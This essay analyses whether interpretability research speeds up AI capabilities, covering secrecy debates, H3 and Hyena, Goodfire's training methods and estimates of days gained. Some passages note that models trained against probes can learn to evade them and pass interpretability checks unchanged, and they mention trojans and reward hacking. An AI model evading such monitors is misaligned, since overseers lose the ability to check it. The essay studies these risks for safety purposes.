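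The published tools that most clearly count as interpretability have therefore produced the least general gain. Unpublished work could be different, because interpretability researchers at frontier companies work alongside the people who train the models, and a company has little reason to announce a diagnosis that made its training cheaper.

### Whether to publish

People argue about spillover because it affects whether interpretability research should be published. If the research speeds up safety more than capabilities, researchers should share it widely, but if it speeds up capabilities more, publishing could do harm. This reasoning applies differential technological development, the idea that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and accelerate those that make it safer. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the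 philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for eventual secrecy in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). If researchers ever understand AI systems well enough to make a real difference to safety, he expects them to find serious capability improvements on the way, and he thinks they would need to start working in private before they do. He supports interpretability research and guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He also thought the field needed to grow, which secrecy would hinder.

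Soares would like a network of researchers from different organisations who share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learn to build stronger systems. He also thinks that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with the capabilities research that people already publish, long before turning to interpretability. His argument concerns a future in which interpretability works, so the lack of spillover to date does not refute it. To refute it, one would need a reason to think that deeply understanding a network would help people control it without helping them improve it.

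One commenter on the post argues that secrecy does more harm than it seems to. If interpretability depends on a single great insight, a small group can find it in secret. But if it is closer to a technology, it will improve through use, as early cars did, and as PyTorch, a popular software library for training networks, did through thousands of small contributions. The commenter expects open interpretability tools to increase capabilities too, but would still prefer a world where capabilities arrive six months earlier and everyone can look inside their models to a slower one without the tools. The six months is only an illustration, and someone who expected a three-year acceleration might choose differently.

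Another reply is that Soares's network would restrain only its members. If cautious researchers stop sharing their findings, the fastest systems will increasingly come from people who like to share and who believe that more capable models will turn out to be aligned anyway. The network may still be worth having if its members are the ones with the dangerous insights, but secrecy would be less effective than it first sounds.

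A third commenter had thought that interpretability had little to add because progress came mostly from scale and from tinkering with architectures. But tinkering takes more compute as models grow, so developers may start looking to interpretability for ideas. The stability research only partly supports this. Wortsman and colleagues kept the compute needed for tinkering low by reproducing the failures of large models in small ones, though they relied on measurements of logits to show that the failures were the same.

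A compromise is to decide separately for each piece of work. A researcher estimates how much a result would help safety and how easily someone could use it to build stronger models, shows the riskier results to a few trusted people first, and publishes the rest. The comparison can be written as

net value = safety progress − X × capability progress

where X is how much harm a unit of capability progress does relative to the good of a unit of safety progress. Suppose that one project gives 2 units of safety and none of capability, and another gives 12 and 1. If X is 3, the projects are worth 2 and 9, so the second is much better even though it has a spillover. If X is 11, they are worth 2 and 1. A rule against all spillover would choose the first project in both cases, and it would also rule out a good deal of useful safety research.

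The effects of publishing are hard to estimate. A few publications probably account for most of the effect, good or bad, so a researcher who has published five harmless papers has learned little about the sixth. The estimate also depends on what researchers would otherwise be doing. If an academic moves from designing better image classifiers to interpretability, developers may get less help overall, even if some of the new work is useful to them. And a result that looks too dangerous to share can still leak, so it may have been better to pick another project.

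Training-data attribution is likely to benefit AI companies more than outsiders. An accurate method would help companies filter their data, trace false claims and get more out of a model of a given size, so they have good reasons to fund it. Outsiders could use it to audit a model or find copyrighted text, but only with access to the training data, which companies keep secret for competitive and legal reasons. Better attribution might therefore speed up capabilities research, and so increase the largest risks from AI, before the public saw much of the benefit. But it could also help safety researchers in much the same way as mechanistic interpretability does.

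This worry assumes that attribution will be accurate and computationally feasible for frontier models, which it isn't yet. The lopsidedness also depends on developers keeping their data secret. Ai2, for instance, released OLMo's data, which gave outsiders the same chance to use attribution as the developers.

### The challenge to name one advance

In May 2023, commenters argued about this under another of Soares's posts, *Request stop advancing AI capabilities*. One said that successful interpretability tools would be debugging tools like those engineers already find indispensable in fields such as computer graphics. Another asked for a single example of transparency research (an older name for interpretability) decisively influencing a substantial advance in the state of the art, and saw "pretty much zero capabilities externalities" in the record.

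Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, has made much the same argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as Dan H. He writes that transparency research has not affected general capabilities so far and takes this as evidence that it favours safety. He distrusts common sense about deep learning because he finds that results, including some from his own papers, are often hard to understand even in hindsight. He would prefer researchers to show the effect of their work experimentally.

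The challenge is fair, but it sets a high bar. It counts only "substantial" advances that transparency research "decisively" influenced, which excludes small contributions, and many of those together could speed up capabilities research. It also covers only results published up to 2023. Interpretability was then too weak to do much for safety either, so its effect on capabilities may have been small only because the field was immature.

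Someone in the thread answered with *Hyena Hierarchy*, a 2023 paper that proposed a replacement for attention and cited several interpretability works.

### What H3 and Hyena borrowed

Hyena builds on H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos), an architecture from December 2022. Both are designed to reduce the computation needed for long texts. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so its computation grows with n², where n is the text's length. For H3 and Hyena, it grows with n log n. If a text grows from 1,000 tokens to 64,000, attention needs about 4,096 times as much computation, while an n log n method needs about 100 times as much.

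H3 uses state space models, which read text from left to right and keep a running summary of it in a fixed amount of memory. These models had worked well on audio but were worse than Transformers at language. To find out what was missing, the H3 researchers took a small artificial task from Anthropic's research on induction heads. In this task, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a token and repeat whatever came after it. They paired it with associative recall, in which the model sees a list of keys and values and has to return the value for a given key.

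The existing state space models did badly on these tasks. They had trouble remembering particular tokens and comparing tokens with one another, so the researchers designed a layer that could do both:

output = Q × memory(shift(K) × V)

Like attention, the layer computes three lists of numbers for each token, called Q, K and V. The shift moves K along by one position, and the memory carries its contents forward through the text. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry". At "Potter", the shifted K describes "Harry" and V describes "Potter", so the memory stores their product, which links the two words. When "Harry" appears again, its Q picks out that entry and the layer returns "Potter". This is roughly what an induction head does, but without comparing every pair of tokens. Even so, the researchers kept two ordinary attention layers in their best language models.

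Hyena goes further and removes attention altogether. Its layers alternate between multiplications of this kind and long convolutions, which are weighted sums over the earlier text. The Hyena paper also used small recall tasks inspired by interpretability research to compare candidate designs before training language models.

Research on induction heads gave both teams a description of something that attention does well and a quick way to test whether a replacement could do it. Nobody at Anthropic had proposed a better architecture, so a reviewer who checked the original research for direct capability gains would have found none.

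Commenters doubted that this proves much, for several reasons. Machine learning researchers have often credited interpretability for an idea, but the resulting designs have seldom lasted. Most attempts to build extra structure into networks lose their advantage as models get larger, with few exceptions, such as attention and layer normalization. Scientists also credit inspiration generously, so a citation does not show that the work would have gone differently without the cited paper.

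This line of research has clearly survived, despite the doubt about whether its designs would last. In December 2023, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, one of H3's lead authors, simplified H3's layer to make the Mamba architecture, and again used a task based on induction heads to test it. NVIDIA has since built Nemotron language models that combine Mamba layers with a few attention layers. Descendants of Hyena have done well in biology, where the genome model Evo 2 uses them with up to 40 billion parameters. These models have not displaced the Transformer, and companies that keep their architectures secret may or may not use similar ideas.

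The doubt about causation is stronger. Associative recall is much older than the research on induction heads. "Neural Turing Machines", a 2014 paper on a network with an external memory, used a version of it. Several groups were already trying to make state space models work for language, and a task that tests whether a model can look something up is not hard to invent. H3 and Hyena pass the test of kind, because induction heads are an account of internal computation, and the test of origin, because Anthropic studied induction heads to understand models and make them safer. On the counterfactual test, interpretability most likely saved some time in designing the two architectures. This is probably the best documented spillover from mechanistic interpretability to architecture design, but it falls short of the decisive influence the commenter asked for.

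### Steering a model and improving it

The more general objection is that no example is needed. Anyone who can steer a powerful system can make it do more useful things, so steering is already a capability. Someone who understood a network well enough to find a dangerous goal in it could also find its inefficiencies. On this view, safety and capabilities depend on the same knowledge, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which an insight will help more.

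The reply in the 2023 thread accepts the conceptual point but holds that the effects can still be measured separately. Researchers would apply a method to a model and measure how it changes both safety, such as success at detecting trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), and general capability, such as average accuracy on ordinary tasks. Hendrycks adds that a safety improvement alone would not show that the method favours safety, because it might have raised general capability as well.

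Some repairs to preference data come close to meeting this test. For example, Xiao and Aranguri's filtering experiments suggest that a repair based on a model's internal features can improve safety without making the model generally more capable.

But an experiment of this kind measures only a method's effect on the model being studied. It doesn't capture what other people later do with the idea, which is how the research on induction heads influenced H3. Someone who had applied the test to that research in 2022 would have found no change in capability and concluded that publishing it was safe.

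Influence functions work with any target, which helps show where each side is right. Coalson and colleagues used them to make models less toxic by targeting toxic outputs. A developer can use the same code to look for data that makes a model more capable, after spending a few minutes changing the target to benchmark-like questions. Nobody can publish the tool for safety researchers alone, so the objection is right about the tool itself, but researchers can measure how a particular target affects a particular model, so the reply is right about each use.

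Some people would also call a repair a capability gain if it makes a product easier to sell. A chatbot that invents fewer links is more useful to a business, and the extra revenue may pay for more training. The effect is real, but nearly any safety improvement that customers notice would have it, even if the model became no more capable in general.

### Using interpretability in training on purpose

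Most of this debate treats capability gains as an accident, but Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues for using interpretability to shape training directly, making models both safer and more efficient to train. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the setup and train again, which Goodfire compares to steering a bus by its fogged-up rear-view mirror. The company wants to see what a model is about to learn from each example and decide whether the model should learn it.

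Its illustration is a text in which a model solves simple mathematics problems while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would make the model better at mathematics and also make it talk like a pirate all the time. To see both lessons, Goodfire takes the gradient at a layer's activations and compares it with the directions of a sparse autoencoder:

score of a feature = average over tokens of [activation × (feature direction · gradient)]

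Suppose a text has two tokens and the pirate feature is active on only one of them, with an activation of 3 and a dot product of 0.2. The feature's score is (3 × 0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.3. A list of such scores, with a plain description of each feature, gives a rough idea of what the text would change in the model. A person could then ask for the mathematics without the pirate talk, and a program would change what the model learns to match the request.

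Goodfire says that deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't work because the model learns another way to represent the same thing. According to the company, some algorithms avoid this by working with gradient descent instead of against it. It concedes that the pirate case is a toy example that a developer could also handle with ordinary methods, such as generating mathematics solutions without pirate talk. Its approach, however, would need no extra data and would work on each example during training.

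Goodfire expects large gains from this. A written comment from an expert carries far more information than a single reward score, and if a program could apply the comment to the right parts of the network, the model might need fewer examples to learn the same thing. In a version closer to alignment, a language model given written principles would review each training example and select what the trained model should learn from it. The company expects most of the early benefit in post-training. So far its techniques shape relatively simple behaviours. The efficiency gain is a forecast, and the essay offers no comparison at matched total cost to support it.

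If the forecast comes true, the gain would easily pass the test of kind. It is less clear that it would pass the test of origin, because a spillover is usually unintended and greater efficiency is one of the programme's stated goals. But the researchers' intent doesn't matter to someone deciding whether interpretability speeds up AI development.

The programme could also make interpretability less useful for safety. Amodei and others hope to use interpretability as an independent check on finished models. If developers also train a model on the signals that the check relies on, the model may learn to pass the check without changing the underlying behaviour. This is a known problem with probes, since a network trained directly to lower a probe's score tends to learn to evade the probe.

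Goodfire reports that it avoided this in work on reducing hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact. A probe supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, but it ran on a frozen copy of the model, so training could not alter the activations the probe read. The method kept working over billions of tokens, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This is encouraging evidence for one behaviour, but it doesn't show that a probe for deception, for example, would still work after being used the same way.

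The company also suggests keeping separate tools for training and testing. Methods used during training have to take little compute because they run constantly, whereas a developer needs to test a finished model thoroughly only once and can use much slower methods. But many of the tools share assumptions, for instance that concepts correspond to directions in the activations, so a model that learned to evade one tool might evade several. Goodfire acknowledges this limit and says that all the proposed solutions would need extensive testing before anyone used them in a frontier training run.

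Goodfire likes the idea of judging interpretability by whether it produces better-trained models, because researchers would finally have a number to improve. This standard would probably speed up the research, but it would also reward discoveries that help with training over those that only help people understand a model. That would bring the situation Soares described closer.

Goodfire says it is not trying to build superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design ever better successors. It wants to learn from specialised scientific models and to speed up alignment techniques, since other companies seem to be racing ahead regardless. But Goodfire expects to release a substantial amount of its interpretability research, and a company that did want to build superintelligence could use the same techniques to train its models with less data.

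## How much frontier training gains

Published tests of influence-based selection have been far below frontier scale, and companies rarely disclose how much of a training run they discard. Any estimate of what frontier training gains from these tools therefore depends on smaller-scale results and several assumptions.

### A worked estimate

Suppose that better data gives a compute multiplier m and that choosing it costs a fraction o of the run's original budget. Then

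net multiplier = 1 / (1/m + o)

If we assume m = 1.5 and o = 0.2, the net multiplier is 1.15. Small models reached about 2x, but only compared with training on random web text. A frontier developer already filters its text much more heavily, so even m = 1.5 may be too high. The value of o lies between what MATES used for its two models.

If rollbacks discard steps that used a fraction w of a run's compute, avoiding every rollback gives a multiplier of 1/(1 − w). The largest K2-Horizon model lost between 4 and 27 percent of its steps to rollbacks, while four of the five smaller ones lost at most about 3 percent. Assuming a 5 percent loss gives a multiplier of about 1.05.

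A run can also fail late and beyond repair. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance (a guess) that this happens when the run is 80 percent complete, and that the developer then starts again. The expected waste is 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 of a run, so preventing such failures is worth about 1.02x on average. The actual loss is almost always zero but occasionally four fifths of a run, so a company that could not afford a second attempt would pay more than 1.6 percent of its budget to avoid the risk.

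Multiplying the three gives about 1.23. Most of this would exist without any interpretability research, so the last step is to decide how much of it to credit. Multipliers multiply, but their logarithms add, which makes logarithms easier to divide up. The natural logarithm of the 1.15 from data selection is 0.143. If interpretability research deserves a tenth of that, its part is 0.0143, equivalent to a multiplier of 1.014. To turn this into time, divide by the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency:

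days gained = 365 × share × ln(net multiplier) / ln(yearly rate)

At a rate of 3 times a year, the answer is 365 × 0.0143 / 1.099, or about five days.

The one-tenth share is an estimate that nobody has measured, and it is low because the counterfactual case for influence-based selection is weak. Crediting a tenth of the stability gains as well would raise the total to seven days, but the right share is probably closer to zero because most of those gains fail the test of origin.

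### How fast algorithms improve

The rate in that formula is the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year. Published estimates differ enormously, partly because they measure different things.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) studies a public competition to train a small GPT-2-type model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Contestants must use the same data and roughly the same model size. Their progress corresponds to a gain of about 1.6 times a year, or about 2.2 times with a rough allowance for better data and better use of it.

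Efficiency gains can also be estimated from prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. It uses only open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divides out the falling price of hardware. The remaining gain is a factor of about 3 a year, though this describes running a model, not training it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools an estimate of this kind with three based on training and gets 0.92 log points a year, or a factor of about 2.5, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5.

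*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. Within families of Llama models that share a training recipe but differ in compute, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit of the logarithm of compute. Among frontier models, better algorithms and data added 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The weak point of this estimate is the 0.168, which is an average over three families. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold yearly reduction and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from 1 to 50 times a year.

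Epoch AI's newsletter post gives a best guess that efficiency grows 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The post explains that this figure looks suspicious because it implies a millionfold gain in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It measures how fast the minimum compute needed to reach a capability level falls once some model has reached that level. The headline figure is a weighted average over several capability levels, using weights the author chose subjectively.

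Some of the middle estimates roughly agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply halving times of six to eight months, including Amodei's guess in 2025 of about 4 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6 times a year.

Here is what each rate does to the estimate above, with everything else unchanged:

| Source | Yearly rate | What it describes | Days gained |
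|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | Training a small model on fixed data | 11 |
| Gundlach, with data | 2.2 | The same, with an allowance for data | 6.6 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | Pooled, mainly running models | 5.7 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | Running open models | 4.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | Training frontier models | 2.9 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | Training, including post-training | 2.3 |
| MIRI | 60 | Catching up with existing models | 1.3 |

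The faster algorithms improve, the fewer days the same saving is worth, because the field would have made up the difference sooner anyway.

The five-day figure counts only algorithmic progress, which is one part of AI progress. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about 5-fold a year. With algorithms improving 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold, and the same gain equals two days of progress instead of five. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports the smaller figure. It finds that compute drives most progress at the frontier. Over the period it covers, compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5.

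### Changing the other assumptions

The next table changes one input at a time from the base case of five days.

| Input | Base value | Less favourable value | Days | More favourable value | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier from selection, m | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Cost of selection, o | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.04 | 12 |
| Share owed to interpretability | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 24 |
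| Yearly rate of algorithmic progress | 3 | 10 | 2 | 1.6 | 11 |

The gain disappears when o reaches 1 − 1/m. At m = 1.25 that happens when o is 0.2, so a modest overestimate of m is enough to erase the gain. If all four inputs take their favourable values, the gain is about eight months. Those values assume that a frontier developer doubles its efficiency by selecting data, that o is close to zero, and that half the credit goes to interpretability, but the evidence supports none of these assumptions.

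The favourable overhead of 0.04 is the most realistic of the four, because it is the overhead per run when a developer uses one set of scores for five runs. With unlimited reuse, the net multiplier approaches m and the gain approaches 13 days. But scores go out of date as models and corpora change, and a developer who has to rescore for every run incurs the full overhead each time.

The lead also depends on whether the gain recurs. A single improvement puts the field about five days ahead and leaves it there, however many later runs use it. If interpretability research supplied a new improvement of the same size every year, the lead would grow by about five days a year and reach 24 days after five years. Using the same method on next year's corpus only preserves the existing improvement, so it doesn't count as a new one.

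Past gains from data quality are a reason to doubt that m is as high as 1.5. Gundlach suspects that better data, with the amount held fixed, made training 2 to 4 times more efficient between GPT-2 in 2019 and its replications in 2024, or 1.15 to 1.32 times a year. An m of 1.5 would then mean that attribution alone delivered more than the whole field's work on data quality does in a typical year. These figures are far from conclusive, because they come from one benchmark, HellaSwag, and from models of GPT-2's size. Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for most software progress, which would presumably allow a much higher ceiling.

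### How developers choose their data

The K2 Team's choice of data mix for K2-Horizon is unusually well documented. The team compared three candidate mixes built from the same sources. One was heavy on web text, one on mathematics, and one on text in the style of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data, meaning questions or instructions paired with good answers.

For each mix, the team trained 33 small models with 36 million to 1.5 billion parameters and recorded their losses on various kinds of held-out text. They fitted a formula for each kind of loss as a function of model size and training tokens, then used these formulas to predict the losses of much larger models trained on 20 trillion tokens. They converted the predicted losses into scores on 13 benchmarks using a second set of formulas, which they had fitted on checkpoints from earlier experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

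| Mix | Share of web text | Measured average, 1.5B model | Predicted average, 7B | Predicted average, 31.2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 36.8% | 36.6 | 53.6 | 57.4 |
| Mathematics-heavy | 24.5% | between the other two | 53.1 | 56.7 |
| SFT-heavy | 23.0% | 40.5 | 51.3 | 55.1 |

The mix that did best in the small runs was predicted to do worst at larger scale. The K2 Team attributes this to SFT-style text helping quickly but soon leveling off, while larger models can keep learning from varied web text. The team followed the predictions and chose the web-heavy mix, and later moved about four percentage points from web text to multilingual and mathematical data.

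The predictions are for a model about 20 times the size of the largest small model and trained on 340 times as much data. The predicted lead over the mathematics-heavy mix is only 0.7 points, which could easily be an error in the formulas. Confirming the reversal would require full-size runs on the rejected mixes, which the predictions were meant to make unnecessary.

Even so, the reversal is a reason to doubt influence scores from small proxies. If small models overvalue instructions and responses, their influence scores may share that bias, and PDS used both a small proxy and a target made up of instructions and responses.

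The method also took little compute. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the 99 small models would have used about 1.2 percent of the 32B model's pretraining compute even if all of them had been as large as the largest. This figure excludes the earlier experiments, but it is far below the 20 percent assumed above for influence-based selection.

*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) divides methods for predicting a good data mix into fitted scaling laws like these, proxy models that learn a weight for each source, and regression on many small runs. As its title indicates, such experiments can mislead when they repeat data differently from the full run. A small run may use a scarce source only once, while the full run goes through it several times.

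Other developers test their choices directly. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two training branches that start from the same checkpoint, when the learning rate begins to fall. The only difference is that instruction data makes up 7 percent of the training data in one branch. Benchmark scores rose sharply in both, so a developer who had trained only the branch with instruction data might have credited that data with an improvement that happened without it.

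Developers can also learn a lot by reading the data, without computing gradients. When the K2 Team looked at the mathematics problems that produced the longest answers, it found that most asked whether a large number is prime or what its prime factors are. The team had expected to find the hardest problems. Such questions made up 4 percent of the problems but 59 to 70 percent of the answers that ran over the length limit. The team also noticed that 73 percent of its synthetic programming tasks ended with "Good luck!" and removed the phrase.

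### No use or no disclosure

*Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* interviewed 10 practitioners in 2023. Attribution was not well known among them, and none of them used it. Model developers mostly relied on their own experience to curate data, although they often considered data quality the most important factor in performance. The sample was small, and the tools have improved a great deal since then.

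Frontier companies say little about how they curate data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company used several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification", so it may have used others that the card doesn't name. The card's alignment assessment also contains a review of training data, covering matters such as reward hacking, and an analysis of the model's internals. Anthropic clearly has the expertise to use attribution, but it presented its work on influence functions as a way to learn how models generalise, for instance whether they splice together passages from the training data.

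The documented uses at large developers are repairs, such as those to Claude's Russian answers and Ai2's preference data. The best documented cases of influence-based selection of pretraining data involve research models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

A company's silence about data attribution is stronger evidence that it doesn't use the method if the company would normally disclose it. Suppose the initial estimate is a 30 percent chance that a developer selects data with attribution. If a secretive company that used attribution would mention it only one time in ten, its silence lowers the estimate to 28 percent. If an open developer would mention it nine times in ten, silence lowers the estimate to 4 percent. Open releases therefore provide much better evidence of whether attribution is in use, but they come from developers with smaller budgets and perhaps different methods.

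Frontier developers could be gaining from methods they keep secret. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, the compute developers need for the same capability differs up to 61-fold. Data attribution could explain part of this difference, but so could better filters, architectures or synthetic data. Efficiency also varies considerably among models from a single developer, which suggests that companies don't fully control it.

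### Why the effect could grow or shrink

One reason to expect larger gains is that good text is scarce. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which only 13.7 trillion were unique. Training went through the code 2.3 times on average and the science and engineering text 2.1 times. A developer who has to repeat data would benefit from knowing which documents the model still learns from the second time. Influence scores that are updated as the model changes, as in MATES, could in principle show this, whereas a fixed quality score is the same on every pass.

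Runs are also becoming more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If a run grows fivefold while scoring takes the same amount of compute, o falls from 0.2 to 0.04, just as if the developer had reused the scores for five runs. A late failure also wastes more compute in a larger run. But a proxy of fixed size becomes a worse stand-in as the model grows.

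AI agents could greatly reduce the work of diagnosis. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how well AI systems choose and run research experiments compared with human experts. Its compute multiplier for Claude Opus 5.5 is 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that the experts would need about 2.3 times as much compute to match the model's result. For GPT-4, it was 0.03. An agent as capable as Claude Opus 5.5 could read thousands of high-scoring documents, propose an explanation and test it on small models overnight. That would remove the main bottleneck in turning influence scores into reusable rules.

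But an agent can also use simple methods, such as undoing one change and retraining, writing a keyword filter, or comparing outputs, which Codex did in OpenAI's goblin investigation. *AutoData* (2026) uses agents to search for ways of selecting pretraining data and compares them with a small text classifier, a perplexity filter and regression on 128 data mixes. Cheaper research may therefore raise the total gain while lowering the share that comes from interpretability.

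The strongest reason to expect a small effect is that attribution has to beat classifiers that need little compute. Attribution may also work poorly even without that comparison. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tests attribution methods on behavioural traits, such as heavily validating users' feelings, and its title states the result. Because the test covers behavioural traits, it is weak evidence about selecting data for general capability.

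Training recipes are also becoming more predictable. Because the K2 Team adjusted the settings of four of its K2-Horizon models together, their loss curves were nearly identical after rescaling, even though the models differ almost tenfold in size. Kimi K2 finished training without a loss spike. If w is already close to zero, no diagnostic tool can reduce it much further.

Synthetic data can reduce or increase what a developer gains from these methods. The K2 Team generated about 10 trillion tokens for pretraining. A developer who generates text to order has less need to search for it in a web archive, and can measure its variety by how well it compresses, as the K2 Team did. But a fault in the generator can be repeated in millions of documents. The "Good luck!" fault was easy to spot. Interpretability tools might help find subtler ones.

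Past progress is also evidence against large gains from many small improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates a total efficiency gain of about 3,360x by 2023. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributed 352x, and a better balance between model size and data contributed 3.7x. All the improvements that work equally well at every scale together contributed only 2.6x, and most stability fixes would belong in this group. The paper doesn't cover data quality, so influence-based selection could still be an exception.

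### What a few days are worth

People who agree on all these numbers can still disagree about whether the gain is good. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy will see a small benefit, because useful systems arrive a little earlier and researchers don't need the extra time. The gain will look harmful to someone who thinks alignment is hard but solvable, because researchers are short of time.

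Suppose dangerous systems are three years away. Losing five days would shorten that time by about 0.5 percent, so safety researchers working at a steady pace would get 0.5 percent less done. If the same interpretability research made them even 1 percent more productive, they would still get more done overall. The loss is larger if the last days are far more useful than the first, as they may be when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones.

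Others think that alignment is so hard that only a long, enforced halt would help. They care little about five days of research time but a great deal about efficiency, because it makes a halt harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that governments could monitor large computing clusters and forbid training runs above some amount of compute. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model can be trained with less compute than the limit, so governments have to lower it, and eventually small clusters that nobody monitors are enough to train one. A multiplier of 1.014 would require a limit about 1.4 percent lower. By comparison, *The Closing Window* cites estimates that algorithmic progress as a whole cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 to 60 every year.

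A small gain could matter more near a tipping point. Tadepalli models a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating without more chips or researchers. One condition is that efficiency grows faster than the research effort behind it. Tadepalli's central estimates are that efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year and research effort by 0.86, a ratio of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. The explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Uncertainty about efficiency growth affects the results more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

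A one-off gain would leave this ratio unchanged. A gain of 0.0143 log points that recurred every year would raise it from 1.07 to 1.09, a small change compared with the 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. This probably overstates the effect, because the model concerns the efficiency of running AI researchers, which more efficient training improves only indirectly.
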